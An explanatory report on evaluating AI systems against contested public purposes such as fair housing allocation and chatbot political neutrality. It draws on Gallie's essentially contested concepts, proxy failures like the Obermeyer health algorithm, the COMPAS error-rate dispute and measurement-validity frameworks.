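# Evaluating AI systems against contested public purposes

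## What does it mean to judge an AI system by a disputed public purpose?

Evaluating an AI system means comparing what it does with what it ought to do. The comparison can still be hard when everyone agrees on what the system ought to do, but evaluators at least know what to look for. Many AI systems serve purposes such as fair allocation, political neutrality or public health. People disagree about what these purposes require, and no single measurement captures them. A purpose is *contested* when informed people disagree in good faith about what it means or how much it matters relative to other goals.

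Two cases will recur. In the first, a hypothetical one, a city has far more homeless applicants than vacant flats. A computer system ranks the applicants based on their files, and caseworkers offer flats in that order. The city wants the ranking to be fair. In the second, a company runs a chatbot that answers political questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, whether the state should restrict abortion, and which party governed better. The company promises users political neutrality.

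Real cities come close to the first case. Jurisdictions across the United States have adopted algorithmic systems to help choose who receives scarce housing (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025, *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*). San Francisco's Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing (HSH) interviews people and scores them on how chronic their homelessness is, how vulnerable they are and what barriers to housing they face. Under HSH's *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026), an adult needs between 123 and 160 points to qualify for permanent supportive housing, which is affordable housing with services such as case management. HSH expects roughly 10 to 20% of the adults who complete the interview to qualify. Veterans, for whom the city has proportionally more housing, qualify from 90 points. Who gets a referral therefore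 depends on supply as well as need.

A police department that buys a model to predict crime may want to treat all crime equally, but that could mean sending officers where crime is highest, to make the most arrests, or giving a crime in a quiet district the same chance of a police response as a crime in a dangerous one. By contrast, when two graders disagree about a solution to a mathematics problem with a known answer, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can find out which. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, draw a similar contrast with medicine and aviation, where designers of decision aids can usually count on wide agreement about both the ends and the means.

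### Three kinds of dispute

Some disagreements about an AI system concern facts and means. One is whether a flat would prevent more harm if it went to a man who has slept outdoors for ten years or to a family evicted last month. Another is whether the chatbot stated the crime figures correctly. The police department likewise has to find out whether community policing prevents more crime than a faster response to reports. More data can settle such disputes, at least in principle. The city can follow its applicants for some years and compare their outcomes. In practice the records may be poor and the answer may come late, but the parties agree on what would count as an answer.

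Other disagreements concern what a concept requires. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, use a distinction from philosophy between a concept, such as justice, and its conceptions, which are specific interpretations of it. Two conceptions can be hard to satisfy together, as an example from Los Angeles shows. The city had over 75,000 people living unsheltered and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 policymakers there about an AI tool for matching people to housing. They showed the policymakers one version that equalised the rates at which racial groups received supportive housing and another that equalised the rates at which they successfully left homelessness. Earlier research had found it very unlikely that one policy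 could do both. The policymakers welcomed the general idea of a tool that worked alongside human decision-makers, but reached no consensus on its exact design.

The range of conceptions of justice is wider than these two statistics suggest. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) set out six that are prominent in Western thought. For each, they ask on what basis people can claim goods, who the recipients are, and which goods are at stake. Their worked examples include a tool that gives judges estimates of the risk of reoffending, but the same questions apply to the housing list. A socialist conception would rank applicants by individual need. A utilitarian one would allocate flats to maximise total well-being, which might mean passing over the neediest applicant for someone whom a flat would help more. A communitarian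 one would draw on the city's own traditions and might favour long-standing residents. Under what Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka call "social justice", marginalised groups would state their own needs before anyone drafted a questionnaire. A capitalist conception would leave flats to the market and need no list, and a defender of fundamental rights might object to any list that leaves most applicants without a home.

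Data can influence a dispute about a concept without settling it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss an AI system that decides on loans. One conception of fairness requires equal approval rates across groups, and another requires equal false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan to someone who then fails to repay it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, equal approval rates sometimes harmed a disadvantaged group, because its members received many loans they could not afford, and defaulting harmed them more than the extra access to credit helped them. This finding is a good reason to hesitate over equal approval rates, but only for someone who already thinks that fairness in lending depends on how borrowers end up.

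One response is to measure every dimension of the purpose. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recommends this for political neutrality, on the grounds that each dimension, such as refusal or avoidance, captures only part of the idea. A chatbot that declines every question about abortion would score perfectly on refusal but disappoint anyone who thinks neutrality means giving each side its best case, which is a reason to record both. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that someone must still decide whether the results are acceptable, and to do that they need to know which measure matters most for the particular use.

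Disagreements remain about how much each value counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ranking policy helps 500 people a year out of homelessness and leaves a gap of ten percentage points between two racial groups, while another helps 460 people and leaves a gap of two. Two council members could accept all four numbers, agree on what "fair" and "effective" mean, and still vote differently. Better data would make the figures more precise, but the members would still have to decide whether narrowing the gap by eight points justifies helping 40 fewer people out of homelessness each year.

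Scarcity makes these choices about weighting hard to avoid. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) concludes that prioritisation under severe scarcity inevitably creates worse-off groups, and that the size of the gap depends on how the prioritisation works. The paper cites the ethnographer Passaro's older argument that North American services put single adult men last at every level, as an unintended result of trying to protect women and children. Designers can make such choices without noticing. According to *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024), researchers in the field conflate prediction with allocation, so they do not ask what counts as harm, or which risks should come first and for which services.

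### Why some disputes do not end

Disputes about concepts and weights can outlast every attempt to resolve them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) offered an explanation for some of these disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. People who argue about whether a picture is an oil painting agree on what an oil painting is, but people who argue about whether it is a work of art may not agree on what a work of art is. Gallie called a concept *essentially contested* when using it properly inevitably involves endless dispute about its proper use.

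W. B. Gallie explains essentially contested concepts through an imaginary championship with no points, official judges or closing date. All the teams play a game rather like skittles, but one relies mainly on speed, another on direction, and another on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champion because they think it plays best. In doing so, they also argue for a view of what playing well means. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and the other supporters can admit this without conceding that it plays best.

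Five conditions define a concept of this sort:

- It is *appraisive*: to apply it is to credit something with value, as when an official calls an allocation fair.
- The achievement it credits is internally complex, though people judge its worth as a whole.
- People can describe that worth in rival ways, by putting the parts in different orders of importance.
- It is *open*: changing circumstances can alter what counts as an achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
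- Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish such concepts from ones that are merely confused. All parties must trace the concept to an original *exemplar* whose authority they accept, such as an admired team or a long political tradition. It must also be plausible that their continuing competition helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

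His live examples were art, democracy, social justice and the following of a religion, though he conceded that none of them fits the conditions perfectly. Democracy can mean above all the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to hold office, or continuous participation in political life. He found only two popular descriptions of social justice, one based on individual merit and the other on co-operation to secure a decent life for everyone who takes part. Both could plausibly be found in a housing office. Political neutrality fits the conditions less easily, because people who use the term in competing ways may not share an exemplar. Some may have a public broadcaster in mind, and others a civil servant or a referee.

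Gallie was writing about concepts. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) reached a related conclusion about the problems planners face, which they called *wicked*, as opposed to the "tame" problems of mathematics and much of science. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. They concluded that policies responding to social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and that talk of an "optimal" solution makes sense only after someone has imposed severe qualifications. An engineer can compute the optimal ranking of housing applicants only after someone has chosen what to maximise and under which constraints, and most of the dispute was about those choices.

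Wicked problems also have consequences beyond the immediate task. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI centred on the planet as well as people, notes that some effects arise from the interaction of many components, so evaluating the task alone misses them. A housing list could rank every file well and still change how people fill in the next year's files. Los Angeles already withholds some details of its process from clients, partly to stop them from gaming it.

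Gallie argues that endless disputes about ideas such as fairness can be honest. He accepts that in practical life it is usually wise to suspect that the people arguing just want different things for themselves and that their reasons are excuses. His argument rests on the case of a waverer. Suppose a half-hearted supporter of one team sees a rival play superbly and changes sides. The firmer supporters of his old team stay, but the performance shakes them a little, and they see that their own team must match it. So an argument can have a force that people recognise even when it fails to convert them, which would be odd if people were only pursuing their own interests. This establishes that honest, endless disputes can exist, but not that any particular dispute is one of them.

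A dispute can also involve both self-interest and honest disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses the dispute over artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. The same system can qualify under one definition and fail under another, and the companies that build such systems use definitions with different commercial and regulatory implications. More test results will not end the dispute, but nobody has to assume that every party to it is sincere. The paper leaves open whether "intelligence" meets all of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, particularly the condition that the parties share an exemplar.

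The sceptic can also attribute the dispute to confusion. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and only a shared word makes them rivals. Gallie replies that they are rivals if both developed their style from the same exemplar and both claim to carry it on. He admits that this defence is highly conditional and that the facts of a given case may rule it out. His reply suggests a simple test. An evaluator can give the two ideas separate names, say "equal allocation" and "equal outcomes", and see whether the argument stops. If it does, the parties were confused, but if they still argue about which of the two the city owes its applicants, the dispute is real.

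### Measures, models and judges

Fairness and neutrality are *constructs*, abstract properties that evaluators can measure only indirectly. To do so, they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Los Angeles, for example, has used a 35-question survey that scores each person from 0 to 17 as a proxy for vulnerability. A proxy can fail to reflect the goal, and LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats such failures as one source of misalignment between AI systems and human aims. LaCroix places the question of a system's principals, the people it acts for, on a separate axis.

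People often confuse failing to achieve an agreed purpose with disagreeing about the purpose. If the whole city agrees that flats should go to those most likely to die on the street, and the survey fails to find them, the city needs a better survey. But if half the council wants to house those people first and the other half wants to start with families, a better survey will not help, because the council has not agreed on what the survey should find.

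The chatbot case needs a few more terms. A *language model* is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write answers. Developers often train it further by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use those comparisons to train a *reward model* that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. So a chatbot trained this way already reflects the preferences of the people who made the comparisons before anyone evaluates it. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an output. It might give three points for a fair statement of each side's main argument and take one away for a loaded term. An *AI judge* is a language model that grades outputs in place of a person.

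### Six steps of an evaluation

It helps to divide an evaluation into six steps. This division is specific to this report, and real evaluations often merge the steps or do them out of order.

| Step | Housing list | Political chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the purpose | Allocate scarce flats fairly | Answer political questions neutrally |
| 2. Turn it into criteria | People at the highest risk of dying outdoors come first; racial groups leave homelessness at equal rates | Each main position gets its best argument; no loaded terms |
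| 3. Gather evidence about the system | Past rankings, and where applicants were living a year later | Answers to the same questions in left-leaning and right-leaning wording |
| 4. Apply the criteria | Compare rankings and outcomes with each criterion | Grade each answer by the rubric |
| 5. Weigh the results | Decide whether better targeting makes up for a wider gap between groups | Decide whether fuller answers make up for an occasional slant |
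| 6. Accept or revise the verdict | Keep the system, change it, or go back to the criteria | Release the chatbot, retrain it, or rewrite the rubric |

Disputes about facts come up mostly while evaluators gather evidence. Disputes about concepts arise when they write criteria, and again whenever a grader has to decide whether "undocumented" or "illegal" is a loaded term. Disputes about weight become most acute at the fifth step, unless someone has already settled them quietly by assigning numerical weights in a rubric.

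An evaluation also has to reach a result even when the dispute behind it continues. Gallie observed that people often cannot remain uncommitted, and a city with an empty flat to fill is in that position every week. Whether officials, experts, residents, applicants or an AI judge should perform each of the six steps is an open question, and the answer need not be the same for every step, but every working system has settled it somehow. In San Francisco, a case manager, clinician or housing provider can ask HSH to review a decision not to refer someone to housing, but the person who was not referred cannot.

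## Why are accurate predictions and good proxies not enough?

Health care has a well-documented case of a proxy that failed to track a goal hardly anyone disputed. Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

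Outsiders can rarely study proprietary software of this kind. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' scores from a large academic hospital, the data behind the scores, and records of how the patients fared. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

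If a score means the same thing for everyone, Black and White patients with equal scores should be equally ill on average. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

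The software had predicted costs, not illness. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits, a pattern that fits the researchers' explanation that Black patients had worse access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the software predicted costs as accurately for Black patients as for White patients, so checking the predictions against the bills would not have revealed a problem. But cost lacked *construct validity*, meaning that it did not support the conclusions about need that the health system drew from it.

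The fix is to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. This works because the parties already agree on what they are looking for. But their agreement has limits. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will also benefit most from the programme. If that is false, then even with a better count of chronic conditions, someone must choose between a very ill patient whom the nurses can barely help and a less ill one whom they could keep out of hospital.

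### What optimisation does to a proxy

The hospital's score misled people even though nobody was trying to influence it. When people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States. Caseworkers used an assessment called CANS to score the mental health needs of foster children. The state also used the score to set foster parents' pay, reasonably assuming that children with greater needs require more care. When foster parents thought the rate was too low, caseworkers raised the scores until the formula gave a higher one. Foster parents who helped a child recover could face a pay cut at the next assessment,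 six months later. Of the 20 people interviewed, 17 quickly recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

Caseworkers distorted the measure of one goal to protect another. They wanted to keep children in stable homes, and a dispute over pay could end a placement, so calling this cheating would be too simple. The agency's managers seem to have understood the risk of such distortion. They used a second tool to track seven aspects of a child's recovery from trauma, and resisted combining them into one index because staff are more likely to manipulate a single number.

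A proxy can also fail without anyone manipulating it, because a machine pursues it too well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the person cannot have everything. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

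Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. Optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the person stays that well off, so gains elsewhere within the available resources cannot make up for an unlimited loss of any one attribute.

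Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The ranking system counts only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose to count. A short trial might well end while total utility is still rising.

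A smaller example makes the loss easy to calculate. A city has $10 million to spend on homelessness: x million on flats and y million on the support that helps tenants keep them, so x + y = 10. Suppose everyone agrees that the value of the spending is √x + √y, which means that each extra million on either item does less good than the one before. The best split is x = y = 5, with a value of about 4.47. But the city's performance target counts only flats, so officials maximise √x. They end up at x = 10 and y = 0, with a value of about 3.16. If they had started at x = 1, where the value is 4, moving money into flats would have been a real improvement until x reached 5. (Spending on support cannot fall below zero, which is why the loss here is limited.)

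One remedy is to measure y as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an objective can do better if it covers everything the person cares about, or if the person revises it along the way. They conclude that designing an objective should be a continuing, interactive process. In their model, however, a single person with one utility function supplies the standard for every correction.

Now suppose that half the city council gives support twice the weight and wants to maximise √x + 2√y. These members prefer x = 2 and y = 8, which their formula values at 7.07, compared with 6.71 for the even split. The other half's formula values the same two splits at 4.24 and 4.47. Measuring y was still useful, because both halves agree that flats should get between $2 million and $5 million. Within that range, moving money from flats to support raises the total under one half's formula and lowers it under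 the other's.

AI researchers often use "alignment" for both problems. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. It also treats how to combine the preferences of everyone a system affects as an alignment problem. That usage is reasonable, but "true welfare" gives engineers a target only after someone has settled how to combine those preferences. Until then, the divided council cannot tell how far its performance target is from the right one.

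### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known real dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it discriminated against Black defendants by overestimating their risk. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) cites this finding among the harms of public-sector AI. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The developer, Northpointe, looked at defendants with high scores and replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

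Both observations can be true at once. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why with an identity that links four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
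- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates of reoffending, its false positive rates must differ between them, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. For example, a tool could have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

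| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone whom the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders whom it flags | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. More accurate predictions would lower both groups' false positive rates without changing that ratio. If 95% of flags were right and 5% of reoffenders were missed in each group, the false positive rates would be 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B.

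The developer could equalise the false positive rates, but the tool would then miss more reoffenders or a larger share of its flags would be wrong. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the tool would have to miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. To raise group B's rate to 20% while still catching 160 of its reoffenders, it would have to flag 160 people who would not reoffend, so half its flags in that group would be wrong.

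COMPAS also has an ordinary proxy problem, because courts see arrests and convictions, not every crime. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing. Better records might therefore change the base rates, perhaps by a lot, but the conflict appears in the table even though the table assumes perfect records of what all 2,000 people did. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) traces such conflicts to different views about what a fair system should equalise. Some people want equal acceptance rates, some want equal chances of particular decision outcomes, and others want a prediction to mean the same thing in every group.

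Jain and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams that raises a problem beyond choosing an error rate. A society gives warriors its best food, housing and status, and selects them through a contest at age sixteen. Even if the contest predicted performance in battle perfectly, the children of warriors would win more often, because they grow up better fed and better trained. People who think fairness means choosing by relevant ability would have no complaint, but people who think it requires an equal chance from birth would object, even if they accepted every prediction.

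### From predictions to decisions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, makes a broader case against systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. Developers usually defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The researchers argue that the systems fail by these standards, for reasons that are hard to fix by redesigning them.

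The outcome in the data often differs from the one that matters, as it did with health costs. The people officials make decisions about may differ from those in the training data, and individual lives are hard to predict in any case. Even an accurate prediction of who will do badly does not show an official what would help. Technical adjustments do not remove the disparities between groups, and people change their behaviour to suit the system. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up some of the savings that justified automation. The researchers applied their critique to eight consequential systems and concluded that developers should have to show that such a system is justified, instead of leaving critics to prove harm.

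The gap between prediction and decision may be the most troublesome of these problems for the housing list. A perfect forecast of who will die outdoors would identify the people in most danger, but it would not show whom a flat would help most, or whether the city should house those in most danger ahead of those who would benefit most.

Even when the target is clear, improving accuracy can be a poor use of resources. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) considers an agency that wants to find the worst-off members of a population and can either improve its predictions or screen more people. The paper compares a small increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, with an equally small increase in the share of people the agency can screen.

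In their mathematical model, if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than it is looking for, expanding screening finds at least as many of the worst-off as an equal increase in R². Better prediction helps most when the existing system explains almost none or almost all of the variation. They say most current systems explain about 20%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. An agency still has to compare costs. If extra screening does twice as much good as the same increase in R², it is better value as long as it costs less than twice as much.

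The analysis assumes that screening someone who turns out not to be among the worst-off does no harm. That is plausible for an interview with a caseworker, but not for a flat, which the city then cannot offer to anyone else. A city could use the result to decide how many people to interview, but the result is not enough on its own to decide who gets a flat.

### Who loses when there is too little to share

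*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* concludes that prioritising under severe scarcity creates worse-off groups, and this effect does not depend on prediction errors. In the paper's model, policymakers sort everyone into categories, and all members of a category have the same chance of receiving help. Under a *hierarchical* rule, the agency serves the highest category in full before moving to the next. Under a *weighted* rule, every category gets a fixed share of the budget.

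The paper applies both rules to shelter data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults. Neither rule uses refugee status, but refugees are more likely than other people to be in families, so they are more likely to get housing. If the city can house 5% of the shelter population, the hierarchical rule gives housing to 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else.

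A policymaker might call that a gap of about one percentage point. Someone in the shelter who is not a refugee might say that refugees have a 26% better chance of housing than everyone else. Both descriptions are correct, but a change in the budget can alter one measure without altering the other. If one group's chance is 40% and another's is 1%, adding a percentage point to each leaves the absolute gap at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20. So even the choice of statistic for reporting unfairness can favour one side of the argument.

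A weighted rule that reserves 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults would halve the refugees' relative advantage, to 13%. It would also pass over some families whom the hierarchical rule would have housed. The paper's weights are arbitrary and meant as an illustration, but a city would have to defend the weights it chose.

The model covers a single round of allocation and leaves out lotteries and waiting lists, so real gaps could be larger or smaller. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* does not reject prioritisation. A lottery may offer stronger procedural fairness, but it can be hard to defend, ethically or politically, when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

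### The case for writing the objective down

The city would not necessarily do better with caseworkers' judgement alone. A caseworker who infers vulnerability from how someone behaves in an interview is also using a proxy, and probably not writing it down. Jain and colleagues observe that nobody can measure merit precisely, so any selection by merit will rely on proxies that unfairly limit some people's opportunities. The hospital's software at least recorded a score for every patient, which allowed Obermeyer and colleagues to find the error. Finding the same error in the unrecorded judgements of hundreds of doctors would have been much harder.

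Mökander and Schroeder develop another part of the defence by imagining a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system adjust tax rates, exemptions and credits, learning from how taxpayers respond. Before the system can start, policymakers must state what it should optimise, perhaps a particular index of income inequality. Few citizens would understand the software, but many could argue about that goal and what they would give up for it. Formalising the objective therefore opens it to public scrutiny. Mökander and Schroeder also endorse an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automating routine decisions can make people less dependent on the arbitrary will of individual officials.

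Yet in the same thought experiment, the system gives no weight to anything outside its objective and constraints, so a policy that optimises equality may override freedom, even if the software does exactly what its designers intended. Mökander and Schroeder add that officials' inconsistency has softened the effects of formal rules. If a government applied all its rules with perfect consistency, citizens might find they disliked them.

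It also matters how many institutions use the same model. Two caseworkers with different prejudices may reject different people, but Jain and colleagues warn that when many institutions rely on one model, they can all reject the same people. A written objective is easier to correct than the habits of many individual caseworkers, but a mistake in it affects more people.

Scrutiny helps more when people can see the objective. Secrecy helps Los Angeles prevent gaming, but it also makes a bad criterion harder for outsiders to spot. San Francisco publishes its thresholds, so anyone can ask whether a larger supply of housing for veterans justifies letting them qualify with fewer points.

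## Can a disputed concept be measured?

A published objective gives outsiders something to argue with, provided its authors explain what they mean by words such as "fair" and "neutral". Social scientists have long had the same trouble with democracy, ideology and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

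- The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. For political neutrality, that includes taking no side, giving each side its best case and sticking to the evidence.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition. It names things an observer could see in a chatbot's answers and explains how they add up to more or less neutrality.
- The *measurement instrument* is whatever turns answers into numbers, such as a rubric, instructions for graders or a scoring rule.
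- The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

Their example is text that demeans social groups. They begin with every group and every sense of "demeaning", then narrow the scope to a few groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They use research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics to identify patterns to look for, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. To complete the definition, they specify that each pattern will be counted and the counts added up. The evaluators wait until the definition is complete to decide whether linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers will do the counting, and to write their instructions.

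The order matters because it separates two arguments. Someone who complains that the list of patterns leaves out slurs is disputing the definition, while someone who finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total has found a fault in the instrument. People without technical training can join the argument about the definition, but only if it is written down.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used *benchmarks* (standard sets of test items with a scoring method) for stereotyping in language models. Both came with only a broad definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

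### What makes a measurement valid

Wallach and colleagues take their tests for a measurement from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which gathered them from education, psychology and political science. The examples in the last column apply the tests to neutrality.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example for a neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An answer that mocks one party's voters should score badly |
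| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Counting loaded words misses the facts an answer leaves out |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Scores should roughly match those from a different, already validated test of neutrality in the same sense |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Scores should not simply follow length or politeness |
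| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Low scores should go with more complaints about slant |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers already know? | A chatbot with orders to favour one party should score worse |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers might train chatbots to avoid politics |

A measure also has to be reliable, giving similar results when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

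Contestedness is part of content validity. If a concept has several conflicting meanings, no single measure is likely to capture all of them. Some research traditions therefore call a measure valid only once everyone shares one understanding of the concept. Others ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach take the second position, because people so often need to measure contested concepts. Stating the understanding makes measurement possible but limits what a score can establish. If a chatbot scores well on "neutrality, understood as equal depth for each side", the score shows equal depth, but a critic who rejects that understanding need not accept that the chatbot is neutral. Jacobs and Wallach read the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about values that mathematical language made harder for the people affected to follow.

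Statistics cannot settle what a disputed concept should mean. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual approach for a capability such as mathematical reasoning. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together, and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others. Suppose researchers did this for neutrality and found two clusters, one of tests for equal treatment and one of tests for accuracy. They would know that the tests measure two properties, but not which one a neutral chatbot needs. Agreement between tests can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that risk scores based on arrests will tend to agree because they all miss the same crimes.

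Consequential validity, the oddest item in the table, comes from Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, who argued that the effects of using a measure are part of its validity. A measurement of someone's standing height may be accurate and still be the wrong basis for a kitchen counter if that person uses a wheelchair. One could object that the designer misused a sound measurement, and Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, grants that impact is not obviously part of validity. But she argues, following Messick, that a measure changes how people understand the thing it measures, so its effects cannot be separated from its meaning. Jacobs and Wallach advise against using measurements whose consequences would compromise values "we wish to uphold". This is harder to apply to a contested purpose, because if the city council disagrees about those values,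 its members will also disagree about whether the measure passes.

### How often benchmarks say what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well benchmarks for language models meet such standards. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. After reading those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded how its developers defined the subject, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

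About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring. According to the main text, 47.8% of these definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The counts in the appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would put the share slightly above half. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often fell into this group. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

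These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because experts in the field do not reliably agree on which concepts are disputed. Two reviewers who independently coded the same sample of articles agreed on whether a definition was contested only 49% of the time.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the review and conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity or evidence for it. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because a benchmark can be sound even if its authors never argued for its validity. By Jacobs and Wallach's standard, a benchmark can also use a contested definition if its authors state it openly. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for school arithmetic, but they want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". The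 articles that give no definition are more worrying, because nobody can tell what conclusions their scores support.

### Two tests of a neutral chatbot

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political neutrality within five weeks of each other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from a broad promise that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Anthropic, which makes Claude, aimed for what it calls even-handedness. According to Fortune (2025), that means treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that political bias has no agreed definition, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI calls it an open research problem.

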